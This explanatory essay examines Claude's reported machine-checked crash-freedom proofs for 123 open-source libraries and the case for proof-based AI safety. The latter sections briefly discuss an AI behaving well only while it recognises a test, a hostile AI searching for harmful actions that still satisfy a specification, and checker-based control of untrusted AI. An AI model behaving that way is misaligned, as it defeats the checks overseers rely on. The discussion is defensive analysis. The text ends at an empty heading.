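# What Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries mean for proof-based AI safety

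## Machine-checked proofs and the ways they could bear on AI safety

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported that Anthropic's language model Claude had written computer-checked mathematical proofs that, under stated conditions, 239 small test programs that exercise 123 open-source software libraries cannot crash. Proofs of this kind used to take experts years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). These took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Some researchers have long proposed that people should trust advanced AI, or the software around it, only when it comes with such proofs, but the work of writing them was a main obstacle. If proofs now take less work to write, how much safer could they make AI?

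Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, with a computer checking each step of the proof. The essay *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) traces the idea to a dream, more than a century old, of a "proof machine" that would carry out mathematical reasoning by formal rules. The strongest form of that dream turned out to be impossible, but work on it led to the theory of computation and, later, to proof assistants such as Rocq, Lean and Isabelle, programs in which people write proofs and a computer checks them. Mathematicians have used proof assistants on the four colour theorem. Computer scientists have used them on working software, including the commercial C compiler CompCert, which *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, lists among the field's breakthroughs.

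### Program, specification, proof, checker

Any verification has four parts. The program is the code being verified, either the source code that people write or the compiled binary that a processor runs. The specification is a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. The proof is a chain of logical steps showing that the program meets the specification, and for real software it is often much longer than the program. The checker is the small core of a proof assistant that accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules.

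Of the four, the specification is the one a person must still read. Nobody needs to read the proof, because the checker verifies it whether a professor or a language model wrote it. Nor does anyone need to read the program to be sure of the property proved. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof writing one of the best uses of language models because the checker rejects nonsense and the model has to try again. But the checker uses the specification as written, which may not match what people wanted. Kleppmann expects the hard part of verification to move to the specification as proofs take less work to produce. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, written for the company Runtime Verification, think it has already moved.

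The trusted base of a proof is everything that the proof does not itself establish but that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. It includes the checker. If the proof is about source code, it also includes the compiler, since a faulty compiler can turn correct source into a faulty binary. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives this as one reason to prove things about the binary directly, which removes the compiler from the trusted base.

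### One bad input in four billion

Tutorials on verification often use the absolute-value function, which looks too simple to get wrong. Given a whole number x, it returns x if x is zero or more, and −x otherwise.

Computers often store whole numbers in 32 bits, which can hold values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. Zero takes up one of the non-negative values, so the lowest number has no positive counterpart. When a typical processor negates that number, the result wraps round to the same number. The function therefore returns −2,147,483,648 as its own absolute value, though it is correct for every other input. The same thing happens with 64-bit numbers. A short program in the course slides *Frama-C y su plugin WP* prints −9,223,372,036,854,775,808 as an absolute value.

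A tester who tries a million random inputs has about a 0.02% chance (1,000,000 divided by 4,294,967,296) of hitting the bad one. Otherwise the tester sees a million correct answers and has no hint of the fault. For a 50% chance of finding it, the tester would need about three billion tests.

Suppose someone tries to prove the specification "the result is never negative". The proof splits into two cases, as the function does. If x is zero or more, the result is x, which meets the specification. If x is negative, the result is −x, and the proof must show that −x is a positive number that fits in 32 bits. This is true for every negative input except −2,147,483,648. The specification is false for that input, so the proof cannot be completed. In CppVerify's *Your first verified function*, a tutorial for a tool that verifies C++ code, the verifier rejects the function and reports this input as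 the counterexample.

The programmer can then repair the function, for example by having it return a 64-bit number, which has room for the missing value. Or the programmer can leave the function unchanged and add a precondition, which is a condition the input must meet. The tutorial does this by requiring x to be at least −2,147,483,647. The proof then succeeds for all 4,294,967,295 remaining inputs, without anyone running the function on them. But the function still has the fault, so its callers must never pass it the lowest number. Kosmatov, Prevosto and Signoles (2013) set their students the same puzzle in *Proof of Programs with Frama-C*, just after a warning not to modify a specification merely to suit the verification.

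This specification has a second problem. A function that always returns 0 also meets the requirement that the result is never negative, and a checker would accept a proof of that. The specification in the *Frama-C* course slides excludes this function with a further clause, which somebody had to notice was needed. The clause requires the result to equal x when x is zero or more, and −x when x is negative.

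Testing checks only the inputs someone tried, while a proof covers every input the specification allows. A computer can try all four billion values of a single 32-bit number, but two such numbers have about 18 billion billion combinations. The October proofs cover every input under 64 MB, and the number of such inputs is more than 150 million digits long. A proof can cover that many because it treats whole ranges of inputs at once, as the two cases above did.

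A proof attempt that gets stuck is weaker evidence than one that succeeds, because the program may have a bug or the proof's author may not have found the right argument. To find out which, one can try to prove that the program violates its specification. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* treats such a proof as a concrete counterexample, which a programmer can use to fix the bug.

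### Fuzzing and memory safety

A competent tester would choose numbers deliberately, probably starting with the ends of the range. Real bugs tend to be in less obvious places, and programmers look for them by fuzzing, which means running a program on very many automatically generated inputs to see whether any makes it fail. Modern fuzzers record which parts of the code each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach new parts, and alter those to get deeper into the code.

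Many of the bugs fuzzers find are memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. Languages such as C and C++ largely leave programmers to prevent these errors. For example, an image file's header might give a width of 100 pixels, so the program opening it sets aside room for 100, but the file then supplies 200. If the program copies them all without checking, the surplus overwrites whatever lies next in memory. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. Often it only crashes the program, but an attacker who chooses the surplus carefully can sometimes take control of the program, and perhaps the computer. Because some memory-safety errors leave no visible trace, testers combine fuzzers with sanitizers, which add checks that halt the program at the first illegal access.

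Google's *OSS-Fuzz* does this continuously for open-source software. For each project, somebody writes entry points, small test programs that feed an input into one part of a library, and Google's machines run them. The 239 test programs in Claude's proofs are entry points of this kind. Google reported in 2017 that the service was processing 10 trillion inputs a day. By May 2025, it had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects.

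No other method of finding bugs in open-source code has a record comparable to fuzzing's, but fuzzing still misses some bugs. At 10 trillion inputs a day, testing every pair of 32-bit numbers would take about 5,000 years. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes mature projects that still contained serious vulnerabilities after years in OSS-Fuzz.

Testing remains useful even where proofs exist, because a proof rests on a description of the machine, and running the program helps check whether that description is accurate. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* makes this point and adds that tests rest on assumptions too, chiefly that the inputs tried resemble the ones the program will meet in use.

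### What a proof used to cost

Proof covers every input, but people settled for fuzzing, mostly because proofs take so much work. The usual yardstick for that work is the seL4 microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the computer. A microkernel is a kernel designed to be as small as possible. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented what they believed was the first formal proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel does exactly what its specification describes.

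That is a much stronger property than never crashing. The team wrote an abstract specification of what each kernel operation does, then a more detailed one that includes the data structures, then the C code. They proved that each layer refines the one above it, meaning that the lower layer can do only what the upper one allows. It follows that the kernel never crashes and that every call to it eventually returns. Most of the work of relating the two specifications went into invariants, which are facts that must hold before and after every operation. For example, every reference the kernel might use must point to an object of the expected type. The team proved over 150 invariants, many of which depend on one another.

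The seL4 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C. Its proof ran to 200,000 lines, or roughly 3,500 printed pages by the count in Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*. According to the seL4 project's history, the team finished the proof on 29 July 2009, when it removed the last "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step. The kernel had taken 2.2 person-years to design and write. The proof took about 20, with about 9 spent on tools and libraries and 11 on seL4 itself. Kleppmann calculates that each line of C required 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work.

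Changes to the verified kernel required more proof work. One simple new system call took a day to design and write, and less than a week to fit into the proof. A larger batch of features, including interrupts, took 1.5 to 2 person-years to re-verify. The team thought they could verify a second kernel in about 6 person-years with the tools they now had, but few software projects could consider even that. Kleppmann says that for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would remove them, partly because users pay for the bugs.

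The 20 person-years of verification found 144 defects in the kernel's C code, in addition to the 16 that testing and everyday use had found before verification began in earnest. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of proof, since the early use consisted of a few student projects and a port to another processor, a much weaker test than a fuzzing campaign. Still, many of the 144 were typos or misreadings of the specification, and many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

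The team acknowledged that they had assumed the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct, and had left out the code that starts the kernel. They also accepted the cynic's objection that such a proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They replied that the specification is a third the size of the code and uses simpler concepts, so people have a better chance of getting it right.

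Later work extended the proofs down to the binary, so they no longer relied on the compiler being correct, and the proofs grew to more than 600,000 lines. In a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, Boeing's unmanned Little Bird helicopter flew with the seL4 kernel separating its critical software from an ordinary Linux system on the same computer. A team of professional attackers, starting with full control of the Linux side, could not break out of it. Klein and colleagues say this does not prove security, though the same attackers had succeeded against earlier versions of the programme's vehicles. The test matters for AI because it is an early case of a small piece of proved software confining a large piece that nobody has proved anything about.

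### Three things one might prove

People who hope proof can help with AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, want to prove different things. Some want to prove that an AI system's actions keep the world safe, which requires a mathematical description of both the AI and the world. Others want to prove that the software an AI writes or runs on is sound. The October proofs fall under this second aim, since they concern ordinary software libraries. A third group wants to prove that a neural network, the set of learned numbers from which a model such as Claude computes its answers, itself behaves in a certain way.

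## What Claude proved about the 123 libraries, and how

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team did the work with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal verification. Anthropic argues that AI can now easily find and exploit software bugs, so defenders need a way to show that code has none. The team took existing test programs from OSS-Fuzz, and Claude proved a crash-freedom theorem about each one. The team did not try to prove that whole libraries were free of bugs.

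### The theorem

For each of the 239 entry points, Claude proved that the compiled binary runs to its end and exits normally on any input under 64 MiB. It never crashes, makes a memory-safety error or fails an assertion, which is a check written into the code that halts the program if a condition is false.

To put this a little more formally, let B be the binary and M the machine model, the mathematical description of the processor and operating system that B runs on. The theorem about B has this form:

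> For every input s of fewer than 67,108,864 bytes, and every run r of B on s that M allows, r ends in a normal exit, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.

The theorem covers "every run" because one input can lead to several different runs. Models of operating systems usually leave some behaviour unspecified, such as how many bytes the system returns each time a program reads its input. The theorem holds for every behaviour the model allows.

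As reported, the theorem includes termination. EconoTimes describes the proved programs as ones that "exit normally", and a program stuck in an endless loop never exits. This matters for security because an attacker who can trigger an endless loop in a server can put it out of service without crashing it. But the reported wording has no time limit, so a program that took a year to process some input would still satisfy it.

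Assertions in a fuzz test can make the "crash-freedom" theorem much stronger than its name implies. Suppose a test compresses its input, decompresses the result and asserts that the output equals the original. Proving that the assertion never fails then proves that the round trip preserves every input under 64 MiB. For a test without assertions, the theorem covers only crashes and memory errors.

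Memory errors are harder to define for a binary than for source code, because a binary has only addresses and no arrays. If a program writes past the end of one array into another of its own, the processor keeps running normally. One way to make this count as an error is to have the compiler add sanitizer checks. EconoTimes lists memory-safety errors among the outcomes the proofs exclude, but doesn't explain how the model detects them. A weak definition would miss overflows that stay inside the program's own memory.

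### The computer in the model

The proofs are about a model of a computer that is simpler than most real computers. The model describes a single-threaded, statically linked program running under Linux on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory.

RISC-V is an open standard for a fairly simple set of processor instructions. A machine model has to describe what each instruction does to the processor's registers and to memory, so simpler instructions make for a shorter model with fewer chances for error. Most laptops, phones and servers use x86 or ARM processors. Leip, whose team at the security company Zellic has since modeled x86, calls it substantially more complex.

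The model needs its Linux part because a program cannot read a file or obtain memory on its own. It has to make a system call to the kernel. The model describes how the kernel may respond, and the proofs assume that this description is correct.

A program with a single thread does one thing at a time. When two threads share memory, the result can depend on the order in which their steps run, and the number of possible orders grows very fast with the number of steps. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways.

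A statically linked binary contains a copy of all the library code it uses. Most Linux programs use dynamic linking, in which the system loads shared libraries when the program starts, so much of the code that runs is not in the program's file. A proof about a static binary covers everything the process executes, including the C library, which supplies basic functions such as allocating memory and comparing strings.

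The October proofs used a small C library called musl, whereas most Linux systems use a larger one called glibc. According to Leip, a plain C program with glibc on x86 executes roughly ten times as many distinct instructions before it reaches its own code as one with musl on RISC-V. The string comparison function has 14 instructions in musl, including four jumps, compared with 316 instructions, including 45 jumps, in the glibc version that Leip's team had to handle.

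Real programs sometimes request more memory than the system will give, and those that don't handle the refusal crash. A theorem can require the program to handle refusals, or it can exclude runs in which they occur. Leip's team excluded such runs from its own x86 proof by assuming that the kernel never refuses the two system calls through which programs get memory. EconoTimes reports that the October proofs used a fixed memory budget, but not how they treat a program that exceeds it. They did have to rule out at least one kind of shortage, running out of stack, as the cpp-httplib case below shows.

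### From fuzz test to proof

The procedure begins with the entry point of an OSS-Fuzz test. Whoever wrote the test had already decided which part of the library was worth testing and how to call it correctly. The test supplies most of the specification, so nobody has to work out from scratch what each of the 123 libraries is for. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology news site OpenNET, describes the conversion from fuzz test to formal specification as automatic.

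The next step is to compile the entry point, the library and musl into one RISC-V binary. OpenNET puts the size of a binary at 18,000 instructions. The theorem is about the exact sequence of bytes in the compiled binary, and Claude tries to prove it in Rocq.

A proof about a binary follows the machine's steps. The modelled machine's state is the contents of its registers and memory and the address of the next instruction. The model defines how each instruction changes that state. Where the program branches, the proof splits into cases, as the absolute-value proof did. Loops are harder because the number of passes depends on the input. For each loop, the prover must find an invariant, a fact that holds before and after every pass.

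The image program from the previous section, for example, has set aside room for 100 pixels and is copying n pixels from a file, one per pass of a loop. If i is the number copied so far, a suitable invariant is that i is never more than n. The loop continues only while i is less than n, and each pass writes to position i, counting from zero. So if n is at most 100, every write lands inside the buffer. The loop also ends, because n − i falls by one on each pass and cannot go below zero.

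Claude now has to prove that n is at most 100. If it gets stuck, earlier code may already reject any file with more than 100 pixels, and Claude may only have failed to carry that fact forward to the loop. The program is then fine, and the proof needs another argument. If no such check exists, the theorem is false. A file with 200 pixels is a counterexample, and Claude has found a buffer overflow by trying to prove the theorem.

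When the bug was real, Claude patched the code, for instance by adding a missing check, and continued. A patched program compiles to a different binary, so the final theorem is about the patched code, and the original still has the bug. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, so the 239 are the successes from a larger number of attempts.

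Claude wrote the proofs and the patches, and Rocq's checker accepted or rejected each proof. People still have to trust the machine model, the form of the theorem and the conversion from fuzz tests. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, the programmer and researcher Keles (2026) calls this a "huge" amount to trust, even though people no longer have to trust the compiler, because it includes descriptions of both the processor and a Linux process. Neither EconoTimes nor OpenNET reports who wrote the machine model or how people reviewed it. Anthropic is publishing the trusted components that were not already public and has invited others to verify the work.

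### cJSON: 391 lines of C, 630,000 lines of proof

cJSON is a small C library for reading and writing JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. Its entry point passes the input to the library's parser and, if the parser accepts it, uses the library to print the data back out as text. The C code involved is 391 lines long. Claude's proof is about 630,000 lines of Rocq, or roughly 1,600 lines of proof per line of C.

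Only about a tenth of the proof is about cJSON itself. The rest is needed because the proof covers a complete, statically linked binary, which also contains the code that starts the program, reads its input and manages its memory, along with every C library function that cJSON calls. Some of those functions are more intricate than cJSON. For example, cJSON calls one library function to convert decimal text such as 0.1 into the processor's binary format, and another to convert it back for printing. Both do awkward arithmetic on long numbers, and a memory error in either would crash the program just as one in the parser would.

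Even the tenth of the proof that concerns cJSON comes to about 160 lines per line of C, compared with 23 for seL4, whose proof established a much stronger property. The length of these proofs is therefore a poor guide to how much they establish. The extra length is probably due in part to the fact that a line of C compiles to several machine instructions, and the proof must deal with each one. It may also be because Claude had little reason to be brief, since no person was going to read the result.

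If other binaries resemble this one, most of the proof text counted in the project's totals is about C library and start-up code that the binaries share, and only a small part is about the 123 libraries.

### cpp-httplib: a balanced tree and a bounded stack

The second case shows why a proof that a program never crashes can require a proof that some of its code works correctly. The library cpp-httplib lets C++ programs act as web servers and clients. To prove that one of its entry points never crashes, Claude had to bound the entry point's stack use, and it derived that bound from the height of a tree.

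The stack is the region of memory where each function keeps its working data until it returns. When a function calls itself, the data for every unfinished call stays on the stack, and the program crashes if the stack runs out of space. Functions that process trees often call themselves. A tree here is a set of items in which each one links to at most two others below it, and a function can process the tree by handling one item and then calling itself on the items below. The number of unfinished calls can then reach the height of the tree.

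In the worst case, each item has only one other directly below it, so the tree is as tall as the number of items. An input close to 64 MiB might contain ten million items. If each call needed 50 bytes of stack, the total would be 500 MB, but Linux normally allows a program 8 MB of stack.

C++ standard libraries usually avoid such trees by storing sorted collections in red–black trees, which are rebalanced as items are added so that no branch grows much longer than the others. A red–black tree with n items has a height of at most 2 log₂(n + 1). If every item takes up at least one byte of input, n is less than 2²⁶, so the height is at most 52. At 50 bytes a call, 52 calls need about 2,600 bytes.

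But this bound holds only if the code that inserts items keeps the tree balanced. A mistake there might never produce a wrong answer, since searching a lopsided tree still finds the right item, but it would let an attacker crash the program by sending items in an order that makes the tree too tall. So the prover has to show that the balancing works, even though trees don't appear in the theorem.

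### What came out of it

The 239 proofs that Rocq checked contain about 180 million lines. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, and OpenNET both give this figure. Keles gives a figure of a billion, which is about how many lines Claude wrote during the whole project. More than four-fifths of those lines are not in the final proofs.

The 180 million lines are 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof. According to OpenNET, the proof for a single binary has around 600,000 lines, or about 33 for each machine instruction. That makes it about three times as long as the seL4 proof.

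The proof attempts also turned up hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had not found. OpenNET mentions logic errors and buffer overflows, and gives one example, CVE-2026-56132, a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat. These bugs may be the most immediately useful result for security, because people can fix them whatever they think of the theorems. They are also good evidence that the proofs add something to fuzzing, since OSS-Fuzz had already been testing this code.

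One bug, in a decompressor, appears only with an input of about 20 MB. Fuzzers mostly try short inputs, because they can run many more of them per second, so they have almost no chance of producing the right 20 MB. In a proof, the length of the input is a variable, so 20 MB is no harder to cover than 20 bytes. But the theorem only covers inputs up to 64 MiB, so if the bug had needed 70 MB, the theorem would have been true despite the bug.

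Anthropic and Theorem also compared the two methods on seven bugs they had planted. Fuzzing missed five, while the proof attempts missed none. A sound checker cannot accept a proof that a program never crashes if it does crash, so the proof attempts could not miss a bug that the machine model and the theorem treat as a failure. The test gives some evidence that they do treat these bugs as failures, which was not guaranteed. However, seven is a small number, and fuzzing's score depends on which bugs the team chose and how long the fuzzers ran, so the result does not show that fuzzing generally misses five bugs in seven.

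Two further results go beyond crash-freedom. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a widely used compression format, meets a formal specification. OpenNET identifies the standard behind it as RFC 1950, the public document that defines the format. A decompressor that never crashed but always returned the wrong output would satisfy a crash-freedom theorem but fail this one. The zlib proof is therefore more like the seL4 proof than the other 239 are. It was possible only because zlib has a written standard precise enough to turn into mathematics. Few of the 123 libraries are likely to have a standard as precise.

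For the other result, Claude wrote new software together with its proof. OpenNET reports that the software is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, for a subset of Python. It is written in Rust, with a proof in a tool called Verus that it follows the behaviour of CPython, the standard Python interpreter. The proof relies on a formal description of CPython's behaviour, which could be wrong, so the team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs and differed for around 850, which OpenNET describes as known edge cases. Proof could not have replaced this testing, because no proof can show that a formal description matches a program that nobody has formalised.

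Anthropic has reportedly published proofs for 60 entry points in 25 libraries, about a quarter of the 239 entry points. Anyone with a copy of Rocq can check those proofs, but has to take Anthropic's word that the checker accepted the rest. EconoTimes describes the published proofs as those for targets that needed no code changes. If they cover all such targets, the other 179 theorems are about code that Claude had patched. A plausible reason to hold those back is that a published patch shows attackers where the unpatched version is weak.

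### What the theorem leaves out

Claude proved that 239 test programs that use the 123 libraries don't crash. Keles wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and instead name the property proved and what it was proved about. By that standard, headlines about Claude verifying 123 libraries overstate the result.

A test program calls only some of a library's functions. The cJSON entry point parses text and prints it, but never calls cJSON's functions for building and editing JSON data. The theorem would still hold if one of those functions had a bug. It also covers the functions that the entry point calls only for the ways it calls them. The proof would not protect another program that passed the parser a faulty pointer, or called two functions in an order that the test never uses.

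The theorem also doesn't require the output to be correct, except where the test asserts something about it. cJSON could still be proved crash-free even if it read every 7 as an 8.

The proofs apply to a modelled RISC-V computer, but Anthropic acknowledged that most users run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically against glibc. OpenNET adds that the proofs don't cover threads or faulty hardware. Compiling the same source code for x86 produces a different binary, and the RISC-V theorem does not apply to it. Most of the bugs Claude fixed were presumably in the source code, so fixing them helps on every processor. But the guarantee that no other bugs remain does not extend to x86 or ARM binaries.

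Others have begun to close this gap. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Leip's team published a proof covering complete runs of an x86 program with glibc, though the program was still single-threaded and statically linked. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, went further in one respect. It describes AI-written proofs that the machine code of Signal's encryption library has security properties such as forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still cannot read yesterday's messages. The proofs apply to Signal's unmodified code on AArch64, the 64-bit ARM architecture found in most phones.

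The patches are a limitation of the October proofs, because a change that stops a crash may also change what the program does. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two AI models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, patch six serious vulnerabilities under a range of conditions. Both had low success rates, with success defined as closing every known route to the exploit without wrongly changing the application's behaviour. Sometimes the models fixed only some of the vulnerable paths. A crash-freedom proof would catch that failure wherever the entry point can reach the remaining paths, so the patches in the October proofs should be considerably better in that respect. In other cases the patches subtly changed how the application behaved, which a crash-freedom proof would miss. For example, a patch that made a parser reject some valid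 files would make the theorem easier to prove.

The library's maintainers are best placed to notice such a change, and they also decide whether a patch goes into the version that users download. Neither EconoTimes nor OpenNET reports how many of Claude's patches maintainers have accepted. Until a library's maintainers accept the patch, the proved version exists only in Anthropic's experiment, and the library's users are still running the code in which Claude found the bug.

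## The case for requiring proof that an AI system is safe

Some researchers who want to prove that an AI system's actions keep the world safe would also require such a proof before anyone uses the most powerful systems. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) calls this the only path to controllable AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea into a set of related research projects. Its 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, as well as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers who have warned that advanced AI may threaten human survival.

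### Why testing may not be enough

AI companies mostly judge a model's safety by testing and red-teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Dalrymple and colleagues object that testers can find failures but cannot show that none remain. For example, testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

Fuzzing has the same weakness, but tests of a capable AI have another, because the AI might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. A software library behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit whose founders come from cryptography and other fields, also argues that tests cannot rule out important kinds of problem. It wants people to specify safety properties in advance and build systems whose guarantees they can analyse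 before deployment.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI today with bridge-building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within the decade. Once engineers had a better theory, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good argument for having a theory of why a system is safe, but a weaker one for formal proof, because bridge engineers rely on calculations, inspections and generous safety margins.

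Tegmark and Omohundro argue more directly for proof. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property holds in every state the computer can reach, a proof of it exists, even if the proof has to list all the states. If no proof exists, there must be some way to violate the property. A sufficiently powerful AI may find it, and would use it if the AI were malicious.

This reasoning is sound about whether a proof exists, but people can only act on proofs they have found. A system that nobody has proved safe may still be safe, or it may have a flaw that no AI could ever find. For example, anyone who guesses a 256-bit key can open whatever it protects, but the chance that a guess is right is about one in 10⁷⁷. So the argument does not show that unproved systems will fail, but it does give a reason to want a proof. Without one, people have to rely on evidence, and Tegmark and Omohundro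 point out that an intelligent adversary can manufacture evidence.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues propose an approach called guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee, ideally a proof, that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

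The October proofs had simple versions of all three. The world was a RISC-V processor running Linux, the specification was that the program must not crash, and Rocq checked the proofs. But that specification concerns only what happens inside a computer. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone depends on what they do with it, so specifying harm requires a model of the world outside the computer.

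To see how the parts fit together, suppose an AI controls the pump that fills a 1,000-litre chemical tank. Every minute it chooses how many litres to pump in, while the factory draws off an unpredictable amount. The specification is that the tank never overflows. The world model might have two rules:

- The new level is the old level, plus what the AI pumps in, minus what the factory draws off, which can be anything from 0 to 50 litres.
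- The pump follows its instructions, except that in any given minute it has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of jamming open.

The developers then put a small program between the AI and the pump. It allows the AI to add x litres only if the current level plus x is at most 1,000 litres. Even if the factory draws off nothing, the level cannot pass 1,000 unless the pump jams. This proves that, given the world model, the chance of an overflow starting in any minute is at most one in a billion. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI chooses x, so the AI can be a neural network that nobody understands.

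The general claim has the same form. Let H be the specified harm and ε the largest chance of it that people will accept per decision. The verifier has to establish that

> P_M(H | a) ≤ ε, for every action a that the system may take and every world model M that the developers consider possible.

The example treats the factory's unpredictable demand the way Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people. Nobody can predict exactly what a person will do, so the model specifies a set of possible behaviours and the proof has to cover all of them, as the October proofs did with Linux's possible responses. A larger set makes it safer to assume that people's behaviour will fall within it, but a set that includes everything people might do could make it impossible to prove any useful action safe.

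If rain can get into the tank but the model leaves it out, the tank can overflow despite the proof. The definition of guaranteed safe AI therefore requires the world model to include every future effect relevant to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where possible. It also requires the specification to reflect the risks society is willing to accept, ideally after collective deliberation.

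Critics doubt that anyone can model the world well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. They add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. This last reply is less convincing, because the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form people could not inspect.

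### How small the chance has to be

One in a billion sounds safe, and for the tank it is. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance of an overflow in a year is at most about 0.05%. But a widely used AI system might make a million decisions a day, or 365 million a year. If each has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of causing the specified harm, the chance of a year without harm is

> (1 − 10⁻⁹)^365,000,000 ≈ 0.69.

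The bound therefore allows roughly a 30% chance of harm within the year, though the true chance might be much lower, since ε is only a ceiling. If the decisions are not independent, the ceiling rises to 36.5%, the sum of the individual chances.

To bring the yearly chance down to 1%, ε would have to be about one in 36 billion. For a harm such as human extinction, people might want a yearly chance below one in a million, which would require an ε of about one in 365 trillion.

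The best practical reason to prefer proof to testing is that testing takes too long to confirm rates of harm this low. To show with 95% confidence that a system causes harm less than once in a billion decisions, testers would have to watch about three billion decisions without seeing any harm. At a million decisions a day, this would take over eight years. Showing that the system meets the one-in-36-billion target would take about 300 years. Even then, the result would hold only if future decisions resembled the ones in the test.

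However, the same arithmetic applies to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider an AI that is proved perfectly safe within a model that has up to an ε chance of being wrong at each of n steps. The proof then guarantees only a (1 − ε)ⁿ chance of avoiding harm. If ε is one in a billion, the chance of harm over 365 million steps could still be 30%. So developers would need to know how reliable their world model is to about the same precision, and they can learn that only by observing the world.

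### Why an untrusted AI can supply the proof

Proving such claims about complex systems would take far more work than people could do, so the proposal depends on getting AI to write the proofs. People who don't trust the AI can still rely on its proofs, because a proof is easy to check even if it was hard to find.

Tegmark and Omohundro describe a proof as a string of symbols. With an alphabet of two symbols, there are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of length 100, or about a thousand billion billion billion, and each symbol added to the string doubles the number. Trying them all to find a proof is hopeless, but a checker only has to read the one string it receives. Metamath, one of the simplest proof systems, has a checker with 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

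AI can make the search manageable by breaking a problem into parts, as programmers do. If a proof of 100 symbols splits into two separate proofs of 50, a searcher has to try at most 2⁵⁰ strings for each instead of 2¹⁰⁰ for the whole, which is over 500 trillion times fewer in total. Knowing where to split the proof is difficult and takes the kind of informed guess that language models are good at.

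The argument for using an untrusted AI then goes as follows:

1. People write the world model, the specification and the checker, or at least examine them carefully.
2. The AI proposes an action or a program, with a proof that it meets the specification.
3. The checker examines the proof. If any step is invalid, the proposal is rejected.
4. If the AI lies, makes a mistake or refuses to give a proof, nothing happens.

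If the checker has no flaws, no AI can prove something false, however intelligent it is, so people don't need to know whether the AI is honest. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof, but not the checker.

The proof can be about a single proposed action, so no one has to prove anything about the neural network that proposed it. But safety then depends heavily on the specification, because a hostile AI could search for harmful actions that satisfy it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem, in which a measure that normally tracks harm stops doing so once a powerful system optimises for it.

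They also suggest a precaution for the AI that writes the proofs. It could be trained only on mathematics and computer science and interact only with a proof assistant, so that it would have little information about the outside world and no way to affect it. The October proofs came from Claude, a general-purpose model, so the demonstration did not include this precaution. This does not affect whether the proofs are valid.

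### A prediction that came true

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI was not yet powerful enough to verify software without human help, but that it might be soon. Their evidence came mostly from mathematics. In 2020, an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in a Metamath collection, and two years later one from Meta proved 82.6%. They thought automated proof was about to have the kind of revolution that machine learning had brought to other fields around 2014. They described the seL4 proof as the product of "gargantuan effort" and said AI would have to do such work rapidly and at scale.

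Three years later, Claude took a few weeks to write far more proof text than the seL4 team had. A second result makes it unlikely that Claude can do this only for software. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days, writing 13 million lines in Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

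People who want proof to be a requirement can fairly say they predicted these results. But besides large proofs, the proposal needs a sufficiently accurate world model and a specification that captures harm, and the October work provides little evidence about whether either can exist. Claude worked with a machine whose instructions follow a published standard, and with tests that programmers had already written. There is no equivalent of either for the effects of an AI system on society. If anything, the results make these gaps more important, because writing proofs is now less of an obstacle.

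### Hardware that runs only proved code

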